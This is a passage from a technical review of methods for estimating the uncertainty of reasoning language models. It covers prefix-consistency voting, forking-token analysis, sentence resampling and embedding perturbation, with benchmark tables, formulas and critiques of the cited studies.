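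Iwase and colleagues measured both on five open reasoning models: two from OpenAI, two from Nvidia and one from Mistral. The benchmarks were FrontierScience-Olympiad (100 problems in physics, chemistry and biology) and three mathematics contests: HMMT February 2026 (33 problems), AIME 2025 (30) and Brumo 2025 (30). Each model wrote 128 outputs per problem, except Ministral3-14B, which wrote 64. The table gives $r_C$ and then $r_W$, in percent:

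| Model | FrontierScience | HMMT | AIME | Brumo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 / 22.3 | 87.8 / 48.1 | 95.5 / 61.7 | 83.8 / 56.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.4 / 14.0 | 78.3 / 29.7 | 87.8 / 42.6 | 82.8 / 39.0 |
| Nemotron3-30B | 50.9 / 24.7 | 80.0 / 40.4 | 74.7 / 38.2 | 75.6 / 15.3 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 45.0 / 37.5 | 79.3 / 49.6 | 69.5 / 43.2 | 81.2 / 54.7 |
| Ministral3-14B | 56.4 / 26.0 | 74.5 / 32.0 | 77.3 / 26.1 | 76.2 / 24.4 |

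Correct answers came back more often in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. The gap ranges from 7.4 percentage points, for Nemotron2-9B on FrontierScience, to 60.3 for Nemotron3-30B on Brumo. With one regeneration, the within-problem AUROC follows directly from the gap:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1 + r_C - r_W}{2}.$$

For GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience this is 0.719, and for Nemotron2-9B it is 0.537, barely above chance.

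These averages cover only problems where a model gave at least one correct and one wrong answer. Ministral3-14B got 53 of the 100 FrontierScience problems wrong in every run, so its averages exclude those problems. We can therefore learn little from these results about consistent errors, and the study doesn't test whether a low score would help a system decide when to abstain.

### When the weighted vote can overturn the majority

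Theorem 1 covers a question with only two possible answers, one correct and one wrong. Let $p$ be the single-sample accuracy, the probability that one run is correct. If the two answers in a group differ, each gets the same partial vote and they cancel out. Only groups whose first answer came back affect the result. A share $p\,r_C$ of all groups gives the correct answer twice, and a share $(1-p)\,r_W$ gives the wrong answer twice. With enough groups, the correct answer wins when

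$$p\,r_C > (1-p)\,r_W, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}.$$

With GPT-OSS-120B's rates on FrontierScience, the threshold is $0.223/0.883$, or about 25%, compared with 50% for plain voting. If a single run is right 30% of the time, about 198 of every 1,000 groups reproduce the correct answer and 156 reproduce the wrong one. The weighted vote is therefore right, even though the plain vote would go 30 to 70 against the correct answer. With Nemotron2-9B's rates, the threshold is about 45%, so weighting can improve only a little on plain voting.

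This advantage depends on keeping part of the chain. If the model started again from the question, $r_C$ would equal $p$ and $r_W$ would equal $1-p$, and the threshold would return to 50%. The weighted vote can overturn a majority only if correct chains, when regenerated, reproduce their answer more often than wrong ones do.

The 25% figure only illustrates the theorem, because the rates are averages over many problems and real questions have more than two possible answers. The averages probably also make the method look better than it is on hard problems, where it matters most. Iwase and colleagues found that $r_C$ rises steeply with single-sample accuracy, while $r_W$ changes much less. With the slope they fitted for GPT-OSS-120B on science, a 20-point drop in single-sample accuracy would lower $r_C$ from 66% to about 45%, which would raise the threshold from 25% to 33%.

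When there are more than two possible answers, plain voting can succeed even if the correct answer gets well below 50% of the votes, since it only has to be the most common one. Iwase and colleagues also extend the theorem to this case and check its conditions on their data. GPT-OSS-120B gave both correct and wrong answers on 73 FrontierScience problems. On 47 of them, the correct answer was the one that most often appeared twice in a group. On 44 of those 47, it also had the most votes when every first and regenerated answer counted equally. The cubic vote ($n = 3$), which gives extra weight to reproduced answers, would choose correctly on 46, only two more.

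### Comparison with token probabilities

The main competitors read confidence from the probabilities the model assigned as it wrote. DeepConf, a family of such signals, scores each position $t$ by its 20 most likely tokens:

$$C_t = -\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{20} \log P_{t,j}.$$

When the model strongly favours one token, the other 19 have tiny probabilities and $C_t$ is large. Self-certainty averages $C_t$ over the whole output, and DeepConf tail averages it over roughly the last 2,000 tokens. Verbalized confidence and P(True) come from asking the model to rate its answer. P(True) compares the probabilities of "1" and "0" in a yes-or-no rating.

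The comparison uses within-problem AUROC, since the signals serve to weight a vote. The figures below are averages over the four benchmarks, calculated from the individual results:

| Signal | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Nemotron3-30B | Nemotron2-9B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix consistency | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| DeepConf tail | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
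| Self-certainty | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| P(True) | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Prefix consistency was the best signal in 15 of the 20 combinations. DeepConf tail did better for GPT-OSS-120B on HMMT and AIME, and P(True) did better for Nemotron2-9B on every benchmark except HMMT. The low scores for verbalized confidence are less informative because the parser found no number in 27% of the ratings overall, and in more than half for some combinations.

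For Ministral3-14B, the token-probability signals ranked wrong answers above correct ones. They still carried information, since reversing self-certainty on FrontierScience would give an AUROC of 0.682, above the 0.652 of prefix consistency. But a user would need questions with known answers to discover that the signal should be reversed. Althoubi found a similar reversal when switching one model's reasoning on and off. Prefix consistency ranked correct answers above wrong ones for all five models, which may be its main practical advantage.

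These signals reduce a long sequence of scores to one average. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) instead models the whole path of DeepConf's token scores, so the results for averages don't establish how informative those scores could be.

A score with a higher AUROC doesn't guarantee more accurate voting. Accuracy also depends on how strongly the score changes the vote weights. On HMMT with GPT-OSS-120B, prefix consistency had an AUROC of 0.698, against 0.591 for the model's plain 0-or-1 rating of its answers. But with five million tokens per problem, voting with that rating reached 80.7% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for prefix consistency with quadratic weights ($n = 2$).

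Filtering runs aggressively by token probability can greatly raise or lower accuracy. For Nemotron2-9B on HMMT, keeping only the 10% of runs with the highest tail confidence raised accuracy from 48.2% to 56.1% at the same budget, while prefix consistency reached 48.6%. For Ministral3-14B, the same filter lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 34.5%.

### Accuracy and tokens at equal cost

When the last quarter of an output is regenerated, each group uses about 1.25 to 1.34 times as many tokens as one run. For Ministral3-14B the figure is 1.5 to 1.6 times, because the new endings were longer than the ones they replaced. Iwase and colleagues therefore gave every method the same number of generated tokens and did not count token probabilities toward that budget, which favours the competing signals.

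The next table compares plain voting with quadratic prefix consistency at 250,000 tokens per problem. This pays for about 75 runs of GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience but only about nine of Nemotron3-30B. The figures are accuracies in percent:

| Model | FrontierScience | HMMT | AIME | Brumo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 49.3 → 50.2 | 70.8 → 72.5 | 90.1 → 91.2 | 80.1 → 81.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 48.2 → 50.2 | 73.6 → 75.2 | 88.1 → 88.8 | 90.1 → 90.4 |
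| Nemotron3-30B | 40.4 → 43.3 | 73.6 → 74.2 | 93.5 → 93.2 | 89.6 → 93.2 |
| Nemotron2-9B | 18.7 → 18.8 | 46.1 → 46.6 | 70.8 → 70.5 | 73.7 → 73.8 |
| Ministral3-14B | 13.7 → 15.6 | 41.3 → 41.5 | 50.8 → 56.5 | 66.9 → 68.4 |

Accuracy rose in 18 of the 20 combinations, with a median gain of about one percentage point. On the mathematics benchmarks, a gain of that size amounts to less than one problem. The study's error ranges account for the random choice of runs but not the choice of problems.

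Ministral3-14B's gain on AIME is the largest. The linear version already reached 55.6% there, so most of the improvement came from adding the regenerated answers to the vote, not from giving reproduced answers extra weight. This result shows that much of the method's advantage can come from the extra answers, although Iwase and colleagues credit it to the weighting.

Their headline result concerns cost. They measured how many tokens each method needed to get 99% of the way from single-sample accuracy to the level where plain voting stops improving. Cubic prefix consistency needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting, and up to 21 times fewer. One of the two largest savings was for GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience, where a single run scored 33.8% and plain voting levelled off at 50.0%. The token counts for quadratic weights show how much depends on the target:

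| Share of the improvement | Accuracy | Tokens, plain voting | Tokens, quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 46.0% | 45,000 | 29,000 |
| 90% | 48.4% | 107,000 | 56,000 |
| 99% | 49.8% | 2,500,000 | 150,000 |

At the 90% target, the saving is about half. It is much larger at 99% because plain voting gains the last 1.4 points of accuracy very slowly.

Part of that slowness comes from the simulation, which draws runs at random from the stored pool of 128 for each budget and may draw the same run many times. A budget of 2.5 million tokens covers about 750 draws. Counting each of the 128 runs once would give the pool's majority answer with about 430,000 tokens. Compared with that figure, the 21-fold saving shrinks to about 3.5-fold. For Ministral3-14B on AIME, the other case with a 21-fold saving, it shrinks to about 1.5-fold. Drawing without repeats would probably help prefix consistency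 a little too. In 14 of the 20 combinations, the budget given for plain voting is larger than the number of tokens in the whole pool, so the median of 4.6 is probably too high as well.

Prefix consistency saves no tokens when single runs are already so accurate that voting can add little. On AIME, Nemotron3-30B was right in 90.2% of single runs and 96.7% of plain votes, and quadratic weights needed 44% more tokens than plain voting to reach the 99% target. Adaptive Consistency, a method that stops sampling once one answer is clearly ahead, needed 79% fewer tokens than plain voting. A large gap between $r_C$ and $r_W$ doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Ministral3-14B had a gap of 42 points on HMMT, but with five million tokens quadratic weights were less accurate than plain voting (44.7% versus 45.8%).

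### Moving the cut and regenerating more often

Iwase and colleagues varied the cut position and the number of regenerations only for GPT-OSS-20B. The table gives $r_C$ and $r_W$ in percent, with the within-problem AUROC in brackets:

| Benchmark | First 75% kept | First 50% kept | First 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience | 55.4 / 14.0 (0.707) | 48.1 / 8.6 (0.697) | 45.0 / 5.9 (0.696) |
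| HMMT | 78.3 / 29.7 (0.743) | 67.8 / 18.1 (0.748) | 60.2 / 12.3 (0.740) |
| AIME | 87.8 / 42.6 (0.726) | 78.6 / 28.6 (0.750) | 73.0 / 17.1 (0.780) |
| Brumo | 82.8 / 39.0 (0.719) | 74.8 / 18.3 (0.782) | 67.6 / 16.5 (0.756) |

Both $r_C$ and $r_W$ fall as the cut moves earlier. On AIME and Brumo, $r_W$ falls further than $r_C$, so earlier cuts separate correct answers from wrong ones better. On FrontierScience the latest cut is slightly better, and on HMMT the position of the cut makes almost no difference.

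Since keeping only a quarter of the chain works about as well, much of the AUROC may have little to do with the prefix. A correct answer is often more common than any single wrong one, so even a fresh run would tend to match a correct answer more often than a wrong one. Iwase and colleagues don't include agreement with one fresh run among the signals they compare, so we don't know how much the prefix itself contributes to the AUROC.

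Earlier cuts and extra regenerations also leave fewer tokens for new runs. Keeping 25% and regenerating three times uses about 3.25 times as many tokens as a single run. At 250,000 tokens, this setting with cubic weights did worse than plain voting on all three mathematics benchmarks (for example, 70.9% against 73.6% on HMMT). With five million tokens, it did better on FrontierScience, reaching 56.2% compared with 54.5% for the default setting and 53.7% for plain voting. Iwase and colleagues keep the late cut and single regeneration as the default because it uses fewer tokens, and say that the experiment doesn't show whether other models are equally insensitive to the settings.

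### Mistakes in the part that stays

Suppose the task is to count the committees with at most three members, but the second sentence of the model's chain of thought treats this as exactly three. Every continuation from the 75% mark carries over the error, so the regenerated answer will probably match the first one, and the wrong answer will get a full vote. The kept prefix has the same effect as a misleading document that every run shares.

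Iwase and colleagues describe this behaviour in an AIME example, where the model continues along a similar line after the cut instead of repairing its flawed reasoning, and may reach a different wrong answer. The method can catch the error only if the answer changes. Later cuts appear to hide more errors. GPT-OSS-20B repeated the wrong answer 17% of the time when it continued from the first quarter of a wrong AIME chain, and 43% of the time when it continued from the first three quarters.

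By the 75% mark, a model may already have stated its answer several times. According to *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models propose an answer about eight times per chain on average, but about 87% of the time they propose only one distinct answer. If the eight proposals were evenly spaced, six would come before the cut. The regenerated ending would then mostly test whether the model repeats an answer already in its context. The 75% is also measured over the chain plus the written-out solution that follows it, so the cut falls more than 75% of the way through the reasoning.

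Two other studies fit this explanation. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gemini Flash 3's accuracy did not differ significantly between full chains and chains cut at 90%, after which the model had to answer immediately. *The Cost of Reasoning* reports that on OK-VQA, a set of questions about pictures, the predicted answer tended to have a higher final probability when the chain mentioned it more often, even when it was wrong.

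Cutting at many positions would help find where an error entered, but it would take much more compute. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends taking a sample of steps, regenerating each one from a fixed prefix, and measuring whether it stays the same. This takes less compute but has the same weakness, since a step can be stable even when it builds on an earlier mistake.

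### Science, mathematics and the missing commonsense tasks

Wrong answers recurred after regeneration less often in science (roughly 15% to 40%) than in mathematics (25% to 60%). Iwase and colleagues suggest that mathematical errors may be consistent miscalculations, while scientific errors may reflect more diffuse gaps in knowledge, but they present this as an untested hypothesis.

Scoring may explain part of the difference. A program checked AIME answers by exact match, but on the other three benchmarks the model under test also judged whether two answers were equivalent. If the model doesn't recognize that two forms of a scientific answer are equivalent, a reproduced answer is counted as changed. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers of four of the models instead, 9% to 17% of the correctness labels on FrontierScience changed, compared with fewer than 4% on HMMT and Brumo. Nemotron2-9B's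 AUROC on FrontierScience rose from 0.537 to 0.603, which implies a gap between $r_C$ and $r_W$ of about 21 points instead of 7. The study doesn't report the two rates separately under the new judge, so it is unclear whether scientific errors really are less stable.

None of the four benchmarks tests commonsense reasoning, and the appendices add no other task. An older method, *Path-Consistency with Prefix Enhencement for Efficient Inference in LLM* (2024), included commonsense questions, but it reused promising prefixes to save time, not to measure uncertainty. The FrontierScience results can't substitute for results on commonsense tasks either, because free-form answers match by chance far less often than yes-or-no answers.

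## Finding the point where answers diverge

Iwase and colleagues cut every reasoning chain at one fixed place, which shows how uncertain the answer still is at that point but not where it became settled. Finding where it settled requires resampling from many positions in the same text and tracking how the distribution of final answers changes. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) did this token by token for GPT-3.5. That model is outdated, but later work still builds on the procedure.

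### Tracing the answer through a text

The model first writes one text by greedy decoding, called the base path. At each position $t$, the experimenter keeps everything before that position and lists up to ten possible next tokens that have a probability of at least 5%. The model writes 30 continuations from each of those tokens, and a second model extracts the final answers. If $o_{t,w}$ is the distribution of final answers after token $w$, the outcome distribution at position $t$ is the weighted average

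$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\, o_{t,w}.$$

Suppose a word problem says that Tom has 12 apples, gives away a third of them and buys 5 more. The right answer is 13, but a model that reads "a third" as 3 gets 14. The answer shares in this example are invented:

| Position | Text so far | 13 | 14 | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tom starts | 57% | 40% | 3% |
| 2 | Tom starts with 12 apples and gives away | 59% | 38% | 3% |
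| 3 | … gives away 4 | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| 4 | … gives away 4, so he has 8 left | 97% | 2% | 1% |

The shares hardly change between the first two positions, then jump at the third. After "gives away", the model writes "4" 60% of the time and "3" 40% of the time. After "4", 95% of continuations lead to 13, compared with 5% after "3", which gives the weighted average of 59% in the second row.

The choice between "4" and "3" is a forking point, but it isn't an error. In this text the model writes "4", after which most continuations reach the right answer, and the answer entropy falls from 0.78 to 0.22 nats. If it had written "3", the entropy would also have fallen, to about 0.39 nats, but most continuations would have reached the wrong answer. Some errors also produce no fork. If the model were 99% likely to write "3", nearly every continuation would end in 14 from the start, and the share of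 each answer would stay almost constant. This method therefore has as much difficulty finding consistent errors as ordinary repeated sampling does.

The weighted average also limits how much one token can change an answer's share. With two possible tokens, the jump equals the probability of the token the model did not write times the difference between the two branches. Here that is 0.4 × 90, or 36 percentage points. A token the model was 95% likely to write can't change any answer's share by more than 5 points.

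As printed, Bigelow and colleagues' formula for $o_{t,w}$ also weights each continuation by its probability. Sampling already makes likely continuations appear more often, so this would count probability twice and could let a few continuations dominate the estimate. The limit on jumps holds only if every sampled continuation counts equally.

### Two tests for a fork

Thirty samples per token give a jagged curve, so Bigelow and colleagues used statistical tests to separate forks from noise. Their change-point analysis reduces each outcome distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start:

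$$y_t = \lVert o_t - o_0 \rVert_2.$$

In the apple example, the four distances are 0, 0.03, 0.52 and 0.55. A Bayesian model then fits straight lines to stretches of this curve and estimates how many breaks there are and where they fall. The researchers counted a text as having a change point if at least one break was nine times as probable as none.

Measuring only the distance from the start can miss a complete reversal in the model's answer. A model that starts evenly split between two answers is 0.71 away from the start when it settles on the first answer, and still 0.71 away if it later switches to the second. The software also tended to report false change points in nearly flat curves because it rescaled small fluctuations. To counter this, the researchers added a little noise to the curves and tuned a setting by hand.

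Their survival analysis looks at the alternatives that the model did not take. At each position, the hazard $h_t$ is the total probability of tokens that would move the outcome distribution by more than a threshold, which was 0.6 in the main results. For two answers, this means moving about 42 percentage points from one to the other. The survival rate at the end of a text of $T$ tokens is

$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} (1 - h_t).$$

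The paper prints a different formula, one minus the product of the hazards, but the plotted curves fall as the text goes on, and this formula's value can never fall. In the apple example, the hazard after "gives away" is 0.4, so survival drops to 60% there.

Small hazards at many positions can add up to a low survival rate. If thirty positions each have a 5% chance of a token that reverses the answer, survival falls to 21%, although none of those tokens would produce a visible jump on the base path. This helps explain why the researchers found almost no correlation between a text's survival rate and its number of change points.

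They conclude that text generation may seldom finish without a major shift in the likely answer. The survival rate is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because it is calculated as if the model returned to the base path after every draw. In a real run, a model that draws an alternative leaves that path, even if the alternative doesn't change the likely answer, and may never reach the path's later forks. $S(T)$ is therefore not the probability that a fresh run will give the same answer.

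### Results on seven tasks

Bigelow and colleagues analysed about 30 questions from most tasks. This took about a million tokens per question and cost roughly $500 in total. The tasks included two mathematical benchmarks and two question-answering benchmarks, but no commonsense questions:

| Kind of task | Task | Texts with a change point | Mean survival | Where change points were common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
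| Mathematics | GSM8K | 27% | 0.18 | Middle |
| Mathematics | AQuA (multiple-choice word problems) | 30% | 0.33 | Middle and near the end |
| Question answering | HotpotQA | 32% | 0.26 | Middle |
| Question answering | MMLU | 43% | 0.13 | Near the end |
| Symbol manipulation | CoinFlip (tracking whether a coin is heads up) | 0% | 0.20 | None |
| Symbol manipulation | LastLetter (joining the last letters of four names) | 63% | 0.30 | Early and near the end |
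| Story writing | StoryCloze | 7% | 0.27 | Too few to compare |

Change points were somewhat less common in mathematics than in question answering, but the samples are too small to establish a difference. With 30 questions each, GSM8K had 8 texts with change points and MMLU had 13. The paper lists GSM8K among the tasks with more change points, which doesn't fit its own figures. The difference between LastLetter and CoinFlip is larger than chance alone would likely produce.

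Few forks don't necessarily mean stable reasoning. In CoinFlip, GPT-3.5's answer was nearly certain from the first token, so later steps had little uncertainty left to resolve. Large jumps can occur only if the answer is still uncertain when the model starts writing. In LastLetter, the answer often stayed uncertain until the model wrote out the final letters. In terms of the entropy identity, the chain had left much of the uncertainty unresolved. Change points near the end of MMLU texts may have the same cause.

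StoryCloze is the closest of the seven to a commonsense task because it originally tested story understanding. But the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to write a five-sentence story with either of two endings, so there was no right answer. The distribution often drifted gradually from one ending to the other, which is evidence about how a model writes stories rather than how it answers everyday questions.

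Answer matching also affects the counts. On HotpotQA, the extraction sometimes treated nearly identical answers as different because of their wording, so a change point there can mark where the model settled on how to phrase a fact rather than on the fact itself.

### Digits, brackets and spaces

Some forks occur where a reader would expect them. In one HotpotQA question, GPT-3.5 had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Until the 34th token, the leading answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. The model then wrote "Mia", and nearly all the probability shifted to Mia Sara, who was born on that day in a different year. By the end of the text, the token probabilities and the model's stated confidence were both near 100% for the wrong answer. Sampling from the start would have revealed the uncertainty, but not that it came from one name.

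On a physics question from MMLU, GPT-3.5 wrote an equation that works out to 8.9 m/s², the right answer, but then gave the result as 9.8 m/s². The answers diverged at the first digit of the result, where the model had a 54% chance of writing 9 and a 29% chance of writing 8.

Other forks came at tokens with no obvious content. In a GSM8K problem about electricity use, the model wrote an opening bracket after "weekly consumption". With the bracket, the most likely final answer was $3,528, and with the word "by" instead, it was $504. Neither branch usually led to the correct answer, $21, which had been the most likely at the start of the text but later disappeared. Bigelow and colleagues also report forks at space characters. Brackets and spaces change which words can follow, even though they carry no information about the problem.

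These forks are hard to spot from token probabilities. Across the texts, low-probability tokens were no more likely than others to be change points, and the correlation between a token's probability and its being a change point was slightly positive. A token that the model was nearly certain to write can't cause a large jump, so some of the change points at such tokens were probably small shifts, noise, or jumps that the analysis placed a few tokens away.

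Other methods still use token probabilities to save computation. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) generates one reasoning chain and branches where the model's confidence in the next token was lowest. This avoids resampling at every point, but as Papamichalis and Ruane pointed out, token probabilities reflect uncertainty about wording as well as substance.

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) illustrates the problem using a reasoning chain that OLMo-3.1-32B-Think wrote for an AIME 2025 question. The researchers sampled 16 completions at each of 128 line breaks and measured how many were correct. The chance of a correct answer changed by at least 25 percentage points at eight of the breaks, and the chain then reached a stretch where every completion was correct. A method based on token entropy chose ten places to branch, but six were in that stretch. Compared with the entropy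 method, asking the model for its current answer at each break and looking for changes captured 3.6 times as much of the movement in the chance of a correct answer.

This is one chosen example, and 16 completions per break is a small sample. If the true chance of success is 50% at two neighbouring breaks, their estimates will differ by at least 25 points about one time in five, so some of the eight apparent forks may be noise. The example still shows that a fork is not necessarily an error, since the chain passed through its forks and ended with the right answer.

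### Getting the same curve from fewer samples

*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) addressed the amount of computation the method requires. The study used tinyMMLU, a representative sample of 100 MMLU questions, and two models with 8 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was resampled at every token, and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model at every sentence because its reasoning chains were longer. The reference curves used 200 continuations per branch and took 1.77 billion tokens.

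The noise at one position has a simple form. Once the prefix and next token are fixed, every continuation is an independent draw that ends in one of the possible answers, like a roll of a loaded die. The counts from $S$ draws therefore follow a multinomial distribution. If an answer's true share is $q$, the standard error of its estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{S}}.$$

For a share of 50%, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points with 30 samples, 3.5 with 200 and 1.6 with 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. The researchers tested this on two questions with 1,000 samples per branch, and the distance between independent estimates shrank almost exactly as predicted.

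That result is expected given how the samples were drawn. The more informative finding is that the curves became smooth as the number of samples grew, except at a few forking points. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues had described GPT-3.5's uncertainty as more chaotic than its final confidence suggested. *Forking Fast* indicates that much of the fine variation in curves based on few samples is noise, although it didn't retest GPT-3.5.

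If neighbouring positions have nearly the same distribution, their samples can be pooled. Pooling 16 positions with 20 samples each gives 320 samples, which cuts the standard error for a 50% share from 11.2 percentage points to 2.8. But pooling across a fork removes the jump from the estimates. In the apple example, averaging equally over positions just before and just after the jump would give 77% for the right answer on both sides, instead of 59% before and 95% after.

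The *Forking Fast* method therefore looks for change points first, using the answer counts themselves instead of a distance from the start. It then pools counts only within each segment, giving more weight to nearby positions. It uses cross-validation to set how readily it adds a change point and how widely it pools, keeping the settings that best predict held-out samples.

The researchers measured how many unsmoothed samples would match the accuracy of the smoothed estimate. The table gives that number as a multiple of the samples actually used:

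| Samples | Llama, every token | Llama, every fourth token | DeepSeek, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

With smoothing, five samples at every token gave estimates as accurate as about 110 samples without it. The gain was smaller when sampling only every fourth token, partly because there were fewer neighbours to pool. With 100 samples, smoothing added little because the raw estimates were already good.

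Bigelow, Zur and colleagues report savings of about 15 times within segments and about 4 times for locating forking points without losing accuracy. They don't tie either figure to a particular number of samples, and their own tests qualify the second. Smoothing improved the estimates around forks where at least 10% of the probability moved between answers. At a threshold of 15% the advantage disappeared, and at 20% the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. This may matter little for finding large jumps, which are easier to see without smoothing, but it does affect estimates of their size.

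Skipping positions is riskier near forks. With 30 samples, the average error there (the share of probability assigned to the wrong answers) was 0.067 when the researchers sampled every fourth token and 0.159 when they sampled every sixteenth, because the wider spacing in effect missed the fork.

The results may not carry over to long reasoning chains, because the study limited continuations to 400 tokens for Llama and 1,536 for the DeepSeek model. In one DeepSeek example, the apparent fork was the point where continuations stopped reaching any answer, possibly because of the limit. An autonomous AI agent carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction, so an independent replication would be valuable.

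### Resampling whole sentences

Every curve of this kind describes one base path. The model might have passed through different forks, or none, if its first few tokens had been different. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025; accepted at ICLR 2026) argues that a single chain is not enough to explain how a reasoning model reached its answer. One chain can't show which steps were necessary and which happened to appear.

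Their method tests sentences instead of tokens. To measure the importance of a sentence, they keep everything before it and have the model continue many times. They then select the runs where the replacement sentence has a different meaning, and compare their answers with the answers when the original sentence is present. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions match:

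$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a) \log \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

Here $P$ is the distribution without the sentence and $Q$ is the distribution with it. If there are only two possible answers, and a model is right 90% of the time with the sentence and 60% without it, the sentence's importance is 0.31 nats.

This test can fail if the model expresses the removed idea later. In the apple problem, if the experimenter removes "gives away 4", the model may later write "12 divided by 3 is 4". The answer then stays the same, and the deleted sentence looks unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore resample whenever a similar sentence reappears. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds this takes before the idea stops reappearing. A stricter version of the importance measure uses only runs where the idea never returns.

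The same problem affects simpler tests of agreement. If a model regenerates the deleted end of its reasoning and reaches the same answer, the original steps may have been unnecessary, or they may have been so important that the model wrote them again.

Correlation with the answer is a poor substitute for resampling. In an experiment where Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" was accompanied by a rejection 99% of the time, but it had almost no effect on the decision because the earlier text had already determined it. Sentences that state the answer usually come after it is settled, which is too late for a forking point.

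Macar and colleagues also compared the model's own replacement sentences with sentences from other sources. On MATH problems, handwritten insertions had no effect on the next stretch of reasoning in 9% of cases, compared with 32% for the model's own replacements. The researchers suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context than changes to a plan do. These figures describe the text just after the insertion, so they don't show how often the final answer changed.

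Some influences on an answer have no clear forking point. Macar and colleagues gave a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters MMLU questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. They chose 40 questions where the hint made the model give the hinted answer at least 10 percentage points more often, and for each they picked a chain of thought that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint and gave the model the question with the first sentence of the chain, then the first two, and so on, sampling 100 continuations at each step.

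As the model received more of the chain, it usually gave the hinted answer gradually more often, without a jump at any one sentence. Hinted chains contained the word "Wait" 30% less often, so the model may have reconsidered less. The questions were selected because the hint worked, so ordinary mistakes may develop differently. But when many slightly biased steps add up to a wrong answer, a search for one decisive step can miss the cause.

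## Adding numerical noise inside the model

Regenerating text from every sentence of a reasoning chain takes many new tokens. Three recent methods instead add noise to the numbers inside the model. Embedding perturbation and TokUR keep a finished answer fixed and measure how the probabilities of its tokens change. NoisyCoconut adds noise before the model writes anything, then compares the resulting answers.

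An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the network. Tokens with similar uses usually have similar embeddings. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that the network uses to turn embeddings into predictions. They stay the same from one question to the next, so changing them slightly produces a slightly different model.

### Noise in the embeddings

In *Embedding Perturbation may Better Reflect Intermediate-Step Uncertainty in LLM Reasoning*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) look for the point in a reasoning chain where the model was close to writing something else. They test whether a tiny change to the preceding tokens' embeddings sharply changes the probability of the next token.

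Let $H$ be the embeddings of the question and the answer, and let $f_t(H) = \log p(x_t \mid H_{1:t-1})$ be the log-probability of token $x_t$ given everything before it. The random version adds Gaussian noise $\Delta$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every embedding, repeats this 20 times, and takes the variance:

$$\mathrm{Pert}_{\text{random}}(x_t) = \mathrm{Var}_{\Delta}\left[ f_t(H + \Delta) \right].$$

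The model recalculates the probabilities of the tokens already in the answer without generating new ones. One noisy pass covers the whole answer because each prediction depends only on earlier tokens.

The adversarial version replaces chance with calculation. It finds the direction that makes the whole answer less likely and moves every number in the embeddings by a small amount $\alpha$ that way:

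$$\hat H = H - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_H \sum_i f_i(H), \qquad \mathrm{Pert}_{\text{adv}}(x_t) = f_t(H) - f_t(\hat H).$$

A token's score is the drop in its log-probability. The score can be negative because a change that hurts the answer as a whole may make some tokens more likely. For Llama-3.1-8B, the adversarial version added about 0.28 seconds per answer, compared with 0.90 for the random version, but it needed 3 GB more memory to calculate gradients.

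In one MATH problem, Llama factorized 216,000 as $2^4 \times 3^3 \times 5^3$, where the first exponent should be 6. The sensitivity scores peaked at the incorrect "4", while the lowest token probability was at a harmless "we" that opened a sentence.

### Sensitivity and low probability

For small noise, the random score is approximately $\sigma^2 \lVert \nabla f_t \rVert^2$, so it measures how steeply the log-probability changes with the embeddings. The case of two plausible tokens shows how this relates to ordinary probability. If the model wrote a token with probability $p$, and $m$ is the gap between the two tokens' scores before the sampler turns them into probabilities, then

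$$\nabla f_t = (1 - p)\, \nabla m.$$

Sensitivity is therefore the probability of the alternative multiplied by how strongly the preceding text controls the choice. The figures in this example are invented:

| Token | $p$ | $-\log p$ | $\lVert \nabla m \rVert$ | Sensitivity | Distance to a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We", opening a sentence | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| A wrong "4", with the model wavering | 0.60 | 0.51 | 10 | 4.0 | 0.04 |
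| A wrong "4", with the model confident | 0.999 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

Token probability flags "We", while sensitivity flags the unstable "4". Neither score detects the confident mistake, so this method can miss a consistent error, just as repeated sampling can.

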